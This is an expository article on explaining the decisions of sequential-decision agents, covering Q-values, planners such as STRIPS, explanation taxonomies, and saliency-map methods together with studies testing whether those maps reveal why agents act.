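# Explaining AI Decisions in Sequential and Strategic Tasks

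## What there is to explain in a sequence of decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who build or use them. Much of its work concerns systems that give one answer to one input, such as the label "cat" for a photograph, and the explanation has to account for that answer. In sequential decision-making, the system, called an agent, chooses a series of actions over time, and each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. Chess programs and systems that route trucks are examples. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a series of related decisions that an agent makes in pursuit of a goal or a total reward, where earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states may all influence each choice.

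### States, rewards and Q-values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action, described by a set of features such as position, fuel level or weather forecast. After acting, the agent arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state or, if the agent acts partly at random, the probability of each action. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and a person who inspects it sees only numbers.

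The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

The first term is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The rest is the value of what comes next, calculated by averaging the Q-values of the next actions $a'$ over the probability $P$ of each next state $s'$ and the probability $\pi$ that the policy picks each action there. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Since the formula has Q-values on both sides, the Q-value of the present action depends on those of all later actions.

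Take a truck at a depot with one delivery to make. It earns 10 for the delivery and loses 1 for every hour on the way. The bridge route takes 2 hours if the bridge is open and 8 hours if it is closed; the chance of a closure is 0.2, and the expected damage to the truck costs 1. The road takes 5 hours and does no damage. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the two Q-values are

$$Q(\text{depot}, \text{bridge}) = 10 - (0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8) - 1 = 10 - 3.2 - 1 = 5.8$$

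$$Q(\text{depot}, \text{road}) = 10 - 5 = 5.0$$

An agent that maximises its expected return takes the bridge, although no single trip returns 5.8. With damage counted at its average, a trip returns 7 if the bridge is open and 1 if it is closed. The example is about as small as a sequential problem can get, with one choice followed by its consequences. A real delivery agent would choose again at every junction, and the formula would include the values of those later choices when calculating the value of each option at the depot.

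### Learning a policy and computing a plan

Two agents can both arrive at the bridge and leave very different material for an explanation.

One of them learns. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a running estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If the whole trip counts as one step, every crossing moves the truck's estimate for the bridge towards 7 or 1, and after enough trips it settles near 5.8. The agent then has the right number and takes the right action, but it keeps no record of the facts that shaped the estimate: the 0.2 chance of closure, the hours, or even that bridges can close. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the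 table of estimates with a neural network, so even the number 5.8 comes from a computation that is hard to follow.

The other agent is a planner. It computes a plan from a planning model, which is an explicit description of the actions, their effects and costs, and the goal. An early and clear example is STRIPS, a program that planned for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe each action in three parts: a precondition that must hold before the robot can act, a list of facts that the action makes true, and a list of facts that it deletes. In their example, the robot is in one room, a box is in the next, and the goal is to have a box in the robot's room. STRIPS searches for an action that would achieve the goal and finds pushing the box through the door. This action requires the robot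 to be in the same room as the box, so that precondition becomes a subgoal, which the robot can achieve by going through the door. The finished plan is to go next door and then push the box back.

Someone who saw only the first step would see the robot leave the room where the box is supposed to end up. The robot takes this step so that it can push the box in the next one, and STRIPS recorded that reason. Fikes and colleagues stored every plan in a triangular table that shows which effects of each action still hold when a later action begins, and which of them the later action needs. The table for this plan lists the robot's presence in the second room as an effect of the first step and marks it as a condition for the second.

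So a planner has something to look up, which a learned policy often lacks. But a plan may run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and a list that long explains little to anyone, as Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Many strong systems also mix the two designs. Monte Carlo tree search, which they discuss at some length, plays out possible futures in a simulator, and learned networks can guide it towards the promising ones. The result is a search tree, the branching record of the futures that the agent examined. The tree contains reasons, but it may also have a great many branches, and some of the numbers on them come from a network.

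### Why one action cannot be understood alone

The robot's walk next door makes sense only because of a later step, and the same is true of the truck's choice of route. The truck's sensors may pick up exactly the same things at the depot whether the bridge is open or closed that day, but whether the bridge is worth taking depends on what happens hours later.

The agent's choice also depends on its goal. If the company starts to care more about its vehicles, so that the expected damage costs 3 instead of 1, the value of the bridge drops to 3.8 and the agent should take the road, even though the roads, the truck and the weather have not changed. The choice depends on the alternatives too. If repairs instead cut the road trip to 4 hours, the road is worth 6.0 and the agent should switch to it, even though nothing about the bridge has changed. An explanation of why the agent chose the bridge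 is therefore incomplete if it mentions only the bridge.

Baier and colleagues use this to criticise the habit of borrowing methods from image classification. Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number for its share in an output. They can show which features of the state influenced the choice of an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what may follow. That description seems right, though a dispatcher who only wants to know whether the agent reacted to a closure notice may need nothing more.

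People also ask for explanations at different moments. One of the discussion groups at the Dagstuhl seminar distinguished a forward view, over the states the agent anticipates, from a backward view, over the states it has passed through. On one trip in five, the truck arrives after 8 hours with a return of 1, when the road would have brought 5. Looking backward, the closure explains the delay. To judge whether the agent made a mistake, one has to go back to the depot and look forward with only what the agent knew then, when its choice had an expected return of 5.8, against 5.0 for the road. Some events will also lie outside the agent's model or make it change its plan halfway, and Baier and colleagues list both among the things that still lack good explanations. Opponents and hidden information widen the gap between what the agent expected and what happened.

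### The decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment

Baier and colleagues (2026) identify three things that someone who wants the truck's behaviour explained could be asking about: the decision sequence and whatever led to it, the algorithm that makes the decisions, and the environment in which the agent acts. This division originated at the seminar, where groups from planning, robotics, reinforcement learning and cognitive science each wrote down what needed explaining in their field.

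Questions about the decision sequence include why the agent chose the bridge this morning, which states the truck will pass through, how this plan compares with another, and what influenced the choice. For a learned agent, those influences include the trips on which it trained. Other questions are about the algorithm, such as why the agent kept taking the bridge after a week of closures. The answer may be that its learning rate is low, so a few bad trips barely change its estimate. Engineers ask about the algorithm more often than dispatchers do. For a planner, these questions concern how it searches and what makes it discard a plan and start again.

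Questions about the environment are easy to overlook because people often phrase them as questions about a decision. A dispatcher might believe that the bridge is closed on half of all days. The bridge route would then take 5 hours on average and be worth 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent would look foolish for preferring it to a road worth 5. The dispatcher's arithmetic is correct, but their estimate of how often the bridge closes differs from the agent's, and explaining how the agent weighs its options won't resolve that difference. The dispatcher could also be right and the agent's model out of date, which is why Baier and colleagues include discrepancies between the model and the real world among the things to be explained.

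The three categories overlap. The reinforcement learning group at the seminar preferred to divide the subject into agent, environment and task, which treats the goal separately. The 2026 division lists the goal among the influences on the decision sequence but puts the reward function in the description of the environment, so "why does an hour cost 1?" could go under either. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning, finds no consensus among earlier surveys and sorts the work by whether it explains a policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. These targets lie mostly within the decision sequence, which suggests that most of the research has focused there. The threefold division is still useful in practice, because an accurate explanation can fail to answer the question if it is about the wrong object.

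### Local, global, post hoc and faithful

A local explanation accounts for one choice of action, and a global explanation describes the whole policy. This distinction is a little too simple for sequential decisions, and the reinforcement learning group at Dagstuhl proposed two scales, one for how many states an explanation covers and one for how much time. An account of one trip from depot to customer covers hours but only a few of the states the truck could be in, while a map of the agent's first action from every depot in the country covers many states but only one moment in each.

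A post hoc explanation is produced after the agent has learned, for a policy that nobody designed to be readable. The alternative, for which Saulières uses the common term "intrinsic", is to make the policy itself readable, for example as a short set of rules through which a person can trace any decision. The difference matters because a post hoc explanation is separate from the policy and can misdescribe how the policy makes decisions.

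An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision. Suppose the truck's agent learned only from summer trips, when the bridge never closed. It estimates the bridge at 7 and takes it. Somebody then explains the choice with the calculation above, in which the bridge closes on one day in five and comes to 5.8, against 5.0 for the road. The figures are correct and the choice is good, but the explanation is unfaithful because the agent's estimate did not take closures into account. A dispatcher who relied on the explanation would expect the agent to switch to the road in a winter of constant closures, but the agent would keep taking the bridge at least until it had learned from some bad trips. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test of faithfulness (which they also call fidelity), which is to remove or disturb whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether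 the agent's performance drops.

### From expert systems to the present disagreement

Explanation facilities go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that gave advice by chaining together rules taken from human specialists. By 1973 MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, had a command that displayed the rule behind the question the program was asking. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, the command began as a debugging aid. Later versions let the user type WHY repeatedly to climb the chain of reasoning to its topmost goal, and HOW to go down its branches. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a system. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, objected that such a trace shows what the program did but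 not why that was reasonable, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's remedy was to have another program write the advisory program from medical facts and principles, and to keep a record of how it did so. In planning research, which built on STRIPS, Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, had their planner store an explanation of why each plan was correct, but this was meant to help the planner repair old plans, with little regard for human readers. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, to which the modern field traces much of its identity. Baier and colleagues hold that the programme turned attention to single decisions, above all those of neural classifiers. The programme's own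 account, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), reports that five of its eleven development teams worked only on data analysis, where the task was classification, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both, so the programme included sequential decisions from the start but had fewer people working on them.

Researchers now disagree about what an explanation of such a decision should contain, and someone who asks why the truck took the bridge could get any of seven answers. The first names the features of the state that the agent responded to, often by marking them on a picture called a saliency map. The second compares the bridge with the road, because on this view every why-question implies an alternative. Researchers in planning often assume that the person asking has a false belief about the task, so they explain the decision by correcting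 that belief, for example by giving the true rate of closures. A dispatcher who must work with the agent for months might learn more from an overview of its behaviour, such as a few well-chosen trips or a forecast of what it expects to meet. Some researchers prefer to give people a policy they can read, written as a tree, a set of rules or a short program. Others look for a plan inside the network. Finally, a language model can now easily write an account in ordinary words, which may or may not match what produced the choice.

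## Saliency maps: explaining an action by what the agent responded to

A dispatcher who sees the truck turn towards the bridge may want to know what the agent was reacting to, such as the closure forecast, the time of day or a stain on the camera lens. A saliency map marks the parts of the agent's input to which its output is most sensitive, usually with a coloured layer over the screen or camera frame.

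Making a saliency map requires only the agent and an input, so nobody has to write down the actions, their effects or the goal. The basic method is to change part of the input and see how much the output changes, which works on any neural network and on many other programs. The maps can also expose an agent that acts well for a bad reason. For example, if the truck's agent has learned to take the bridge whenever a certain billboard is in view, it may perform very well until someone removes the billboard. These advantages probably explain why the approach is so common. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps among the 90 that explain single actions, and most of the experiments use old Atari video games.

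### Gradient maps

The method began with image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of an image $I_0$ matter to the score $S_c$ that a network gives it for a class $c$, such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would be the answer. A deep network is far more complicated than that, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it:

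$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient (or Jacobian, when the network has several outputs). For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, which computes such rates for a network's weights during training, can compute them for the pixels in a single pass. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the signs, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel and display the result as an image. They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their network, which had learned only from labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on the objects' locations.

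To explain a game-playing agent, researchers replace the class score with one of the agent's outputs. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) did this for a network that estimates value and advantage separately. The value $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$, and the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much more or less it expects if it takes action $a$. In the racing game Enduro, the value map marked the score display and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost blank on an open road, where steering makes little difference, but it marked a car directly in front. The two maps therefore distinguished what affected the agent's expected return from what affected its choice of next action.

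The truck has no pixels, but the calculation works on any list of numbers. Write $R$ for the delivery reward, $p$ for the chance of a closure and $d$ for the expected damage. The Q-value of the bridge is then

$$Q(\text{depot}, \text{bridge}) = R - (2 + 6p) - d$$

and its gradient is 1 for the reward, −6 for the closure chance and −1 for the damage. A gradient map would therefore mark the closure chance six times as strongly as the reward. That ratio is hard to interpret, since one unit of probability is the whole distance from "never closed" to "always closed" and one unit of reward is a single hour's cost. Pixels at least share a scale.

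### Blurring part of the frame

Gradient maps of game agents tend to be speckled and hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the fact that a gradient describes a tiny adjustment to many pixels at once, which usually turns a game frame into something no game would produce. They instead made changes that a person can picture and measured the effects.

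This idea, called perturbation, also came from image classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". But the square also adds grey to the picture, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that this could make a classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant.

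They blur a small region instead. Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M(i,j)$ a mask that is close to 1 at position $(i,j)$ and fades smoothly to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near $(i,j)$ the result looks like the blurred copy, and everywhere else like the original. If the ball in a game of Pong is at that position, the blur spreads it out and the agent becomes less certain where it is.

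Their agents have two outputs, a policy and a value estimate, so each frame gets two maps:

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

$$S_{V}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( V^{\pi}(I_{1:t}) - V^{\pi}(I'_{1:t}) \right)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. The vector $\pi_u$ contains the raw scores that the network assigns to the actions before it converts them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they gave sharper maps. A full map would require one run of the network for every pixel, so they tested every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest.

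The maps changed how the researchers interpreted some agents. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From the video alone, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the moments before the shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because this version of Pong is fully predictable. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on interpreting a saliency map, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) treats such interpretations as hypotheses that still need testing.

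### The planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer beforehand. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one group of agents, the lit pixel showed the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. The researchers trained these agents to predict the expert's choices, expecting them to rely on the hint and ignore the game. Control agents had the same training, but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games.

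They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of one hint-reading agent and one control agent playing Breakout, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy, and the correct answer was the control agent.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
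|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The rise from 35.5% to 58.1% was from 11 students to 18. The answers about what the hint-reading agent was using changed more. Without the maps, 67.7% of the students said it was using the ball, and with the maps, the same share said it was using the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a wrong cue, because nothing in the agents' play revealed it. It is weaker evidence about how much the maps help people. Thirteen of the 31 students still failed to pick the control agent, and some of the improvement could come from a second viewing, since every student saw the plain videos first. The cue was also a conspicuous row of dots that didn't belong in the game.

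### Masking whole objects

People who look at a game see ghosts and pellets, and a blurred patch may cover half of one and a corner of another. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore compute saliency for whole objects. Their program finds the objects in a frame by comparing it with a stored picture of each type. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour, which gives a state $s_o$ without that object, and runs the network again. The object's score is

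$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if its score is positive, which means that the agent predicts more reward with the object present. An object with a negative score is "bad", such as a ghost whose removal would raise the Q-value. The method takes little computation because the number of runs grows with the number of objects rather than the number of pixels. However, it requires a little knowledge of the game, since somebody must supply the stored pictures.

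### Attention built into the agent

All of these methods examine an agent after it has learned. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, instead designed an agent that has to select what it uses. A vision network divides the frame into a grid and produces two vectors for each cell: a key, which describes what is there, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with $V(s)$.) Another network, which keeps a memory of the game so far, produces a query $q$. The agent compares the query with every key $k_{ij}$, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the value vectors $v_{ij}$:

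$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot k_{i'j'})}, \qquad \text{answer} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, v_{ij}$$

The part of the agent that chooses the action receives only four such answers about the current frame, not the grid itself. The weights $A_{ij}$ can be laid over the frame as a map. Even with this restriction, the agent's median score over 57 Atari games was 407% of human level, compared with 285% for a strong network without attention.

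To check that the map showed causes of the agent's behaviour, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the video of Seaquest, a submarine game, at a place and time where none appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. The shot did nothing because the fish existed only in the picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. In four games, the researchers also set every attention weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero. The scores did not fall, so the bright areas contained most of what the agent needed.

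Attention maps can also mark places where nothing is happening yet. In Breakout, the agent's attention settled on a point in the ball's path, and the paddle moved when the ball crossed it. The blur method would probably miss this, because blurring an empty patch of screen changes almost nothing. But attention maps work only for agents built with an attention mechanism. Each cell of the grid also mixes information from nearby pixels and earlier frames, so a bright cell doesn't necessarily mean that the agent used exactly what a viewer sees there.

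### SARFA: what mattered to this action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses chess to show that perturbation methods can mark pieces as important when they have little to do with the move played. In one position, Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in this tactic, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays. The Q-value of the bishop move therefore drops, and the measure of Iyer and colleagues marks the queen as important. Removing a black pawn makes another bishop move more attractive, which changes the policy as a whole, so the measure of Greydanus and colleagues marks the pawn as important, although it has little to do with the move played.

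Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to exclude both pieces. It uses only the Q-values before and after the change, so it also works on Stockfish, which has no gradient to compute. Let $\hat{a}$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state with one feature altered. SARFA starts by converting the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, a conversion called the softmax, and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

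$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

If a change lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is 0, so the saliency map no longer highlights the queen.

For the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes the shares of the remaining ones among themselves. It measures how far these shares have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

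$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

A large divergence means that the feature affects how the other actions compare with one another. Puri and colleagues turn this into a number $K$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as the divergence grows, and combine it with $\Delta p$ by taking the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

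$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The truck's Q-values are 5.8 for the bridge and 5.0 for the road, so the bridge has a share of $e^{5.8}/(e^{5.8}+e^{5.0}) = 0.69$. Only the road is left when the bridge is set aside, so its share is always 1, the divergence is 0, and $K = 1$.

Removing the delivery reward lowers both Q-values by 10, to −4.2 and −5.0, so Iyer and colleagues' measure gives the reward a score of 10. But the bridge still has a share of 0.69, so $\Delta p = 0$ and the SARFA score is 0. That seems right, because the truck earns the reward on either route, so the reward is no reason to prefer the bridge.

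Next restore the reward and raise the chance of a closure from 0.2 to 0.5. The bridge drops to 4.0, as it did in the dispatcher's calculation, while the road stays at 5.0, and the bridge's share falls to 0.27. This gives

$$\Delta p = 0.69 - 0.27 = 0.42, \qquad S = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.42}{1 + 0.42} \approx 0.59$$

Iyer and colleagues' measure gives only 1.8 for this change. The two methods therefore rank the features in opposite orders, and SARFA ranks highest the feature whose change would make the agent switch to the road.

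Adding a third route, a ferry, shows what $K$ does. The ferry takes 7 hours today because of a 5-hour queue, so its Q-value is 3.0. Without the queue it would be worth 8.0 and the agent would take it. Removing the queue lowers the bridge's share by 0.57, more than the change in the closure chance did. But it also reverses the order of the road and the ferry, so $K$ falls to 0.35 and the queue scores 0.43, while the closure chance still scores 0.59. Lowering the score this way is often sensible for a chess player who wants to see the point of a move, but not for a dispatcher who asks why the truck didn't take the ferry, since the queue is the whole reason.

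The scores also depend on the units of reward. If the company multiplied all its rewards by ten, the agent would make the same choices, but the score for the closure chance would rise from 0.59 to almost 1. Puri and colleagues point out other limits. SARFA works by removing features, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce impossible states, such as a chessboard without a king. SARFA also tests features one at a time. If two notices both showed the truck's agent that the bridge was open, removing either one alone would change nothing, and both would score 0.

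### Robots and language-model agents

These methods date from the 2010s and mostly concern small networks that play simple games, but researchers still use the approach to check whether a model relies on the wrong cues. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) applies attention maps to large pretrained networks that control robots. After ordinary fine-tuning on simulated handling tasks, the maps of three such models often fell on distracting objects or the background, even in familiar scenes. The paper adds a training term that rewards attention to the relevant objects. The maps then matched those objects much better, though this is partly to be expected because the models were trained to produce such maps.

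*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency maps change during training, which Greydanus and colleagues had judged by comparing snapshots by eye. For agents built on language models, whose input is mostly text, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides the agent's history into separate observations and actions, including tool results and reasoning steps, and estimates how much each contributed to a later action. This extends the approach backward in time by treating earlier steps as features.

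### What a correct map leaves out

A map that correctly shows what the agent responded to may not show the direction of the effect. Simonyan and colleagues discard the sign of the gradient, and Greydanus and colleagues square the change. A bright spot on the closure forecast therefore shows the dispatcher that the forecast mattered, but not whether a higher chance of closure would make the agent more or less likely to take the bridge. Iyer and colleagues keep the sign, but it shows whether an object raises the expected reward, which can differ from whether it favours the action. SARFA has trouble with features that count against the chosen action. Without the expected damage, the bridge would be worth 6.8 and its share would rise, so $\Delta p$ is −0.17, but Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1.

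A saliency map also leaves out the agent's later steps. When the STRIPS robot left the room to fetch the box, a map of that moment might have correctly marked the doorway and the box, but a viewer might still not have guessed that the robot was going to push the box back. The attention agent comes closer to showing later steps in Ms. Pac-Man, where its attention extends along the corridors that the player could take. Even so, the map marks places in the current frame, and the viewer has to work out what the agent will do when it reaches them.

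A saliency map also doesn't show the agent's goal. Greydanus and colleagues used maps to investigate why their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly. The maps helped by showing that several partly trained agents were following the corridors and ignoring the ghosts, but they didn't show why. The researchers found the likely reason in the reward function, which gave the agent zero reward for being caught instead of a penalty.

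## Whether saliency maps show why an agent acts

Researchers who publish a saliency map of a game-playing agent usually also say what the agent is doing, such as aiming at a gap in the wall or keeping away from the nearest enemy. Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers had checked such claims. They reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims, from 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

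Those three show what a check can look like. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, ran the game several more times, and found that it mostly died of suffocation. It is hard to think of such a test for some of the other claims. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

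The 3 in 46 figure probably makes the field look a little worse than it was. Yang and colleagues alone account for 17 of the claims. The list also omits two of the best checks of the period, the planted hint pixels and the fish pasted into Seaquest, though it includes other claims from the same two papers. So at least 4 of the 11 papers include some test of their maps, but they include tests of very few of their explanations.

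### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Making a saliency map involves an experiment, but Atrey and colleagues object that it changes only the image. The claims drawn from the maps are about things in the game, such as tunnels and enemies. The game never produces a half-blurred ball, so the network may not have learned a sensible response to one.

They therefore changed the game and had it render the new frame, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of each object. They also stated every claim in the same form: a certain feature is salient because the agent has learned to recognise it, and this leads to a certain behaviour. A claim in this form implies a prediction. For example, if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and made gradient, blur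 and object maps for both games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel to the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall and its tunnel sideways, and found that the tunnel's salience depended on its position as well as its presence. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return.

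This is evidence against the idea that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the agent may still aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs one. Atrey and colleagues also measured only the saliency map after each shift, not where the agent then sent the ball.

The researchers measured behaviour in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Amidar is fully predictable, so each score could match a known point on a familiar route, and the agent might have learned to use the score as a guide. The researchers falsified the display in four ways: they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent did worse with the false displays, to differing degrees,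 typically because it died early. But the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the normal game.

The map correctly marked the score as important to this agent, because falsifying the score hurt its play. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or badly, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues also correlated the change in saliency with the change in reward. For the object maps, the coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. In the main text they call all but one of these statistically insignificant, although in the appendix three of the four are clearly significant. Even so, the correlations are too weak to support the maps, because even at 0.27 the change in saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward.

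In the last case, enemies near the player seemed brighter to people watching the Amidar maps, as one would expect if the agent had learned to look out for them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and found little relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency in the object maps. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away, and the saliency hardly changed. They conclude that the impression was false, and report that the other two kinds of map showed no correlation either. But their tables do show a correlation in the blur maps. All five enemies were brighter when they were nearer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so a viewer of those maps would have seen a real pattern. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relation was detectable for only one of the five, and it was weak (−0.13), so distance probably didn't make the enemies bright.

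Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, useful for suggesting explanations that then have to be tested. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole family of methods. But testing an explanation before accepting it is little more than ordinary experimental practice.

### Random weights and chess puzzles

A more basic test is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers, which removes everything the network learned about the game. If the map barely changes, it must reflect something else, such as edges and contrasts in the picture. If a map of the truck's camera image marked the billboard both before and after the weights were replaced, it would not be evidence that the agent relied on the billboard. Adebayo and colleagues introduced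 this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) includes it in a comparison of five perturbation methods on four Atari games. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still reveal nothing about how the agent uses what the map marks.

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people. They gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods: their own SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, or the object method of Iyer and colleagues.

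| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

According to the table in Puri and colleagues' paper, players using the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved fewer than half as many puzzles as they did with no map, and took about 25 seconds longer on each. The text nevertheless calls these maps "marginally better" than no map. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues made players a few seconds faster but lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused players by marking pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic. Two of the three methods left people worse off than no explanation, which is at least as interesting as SARFA's success.

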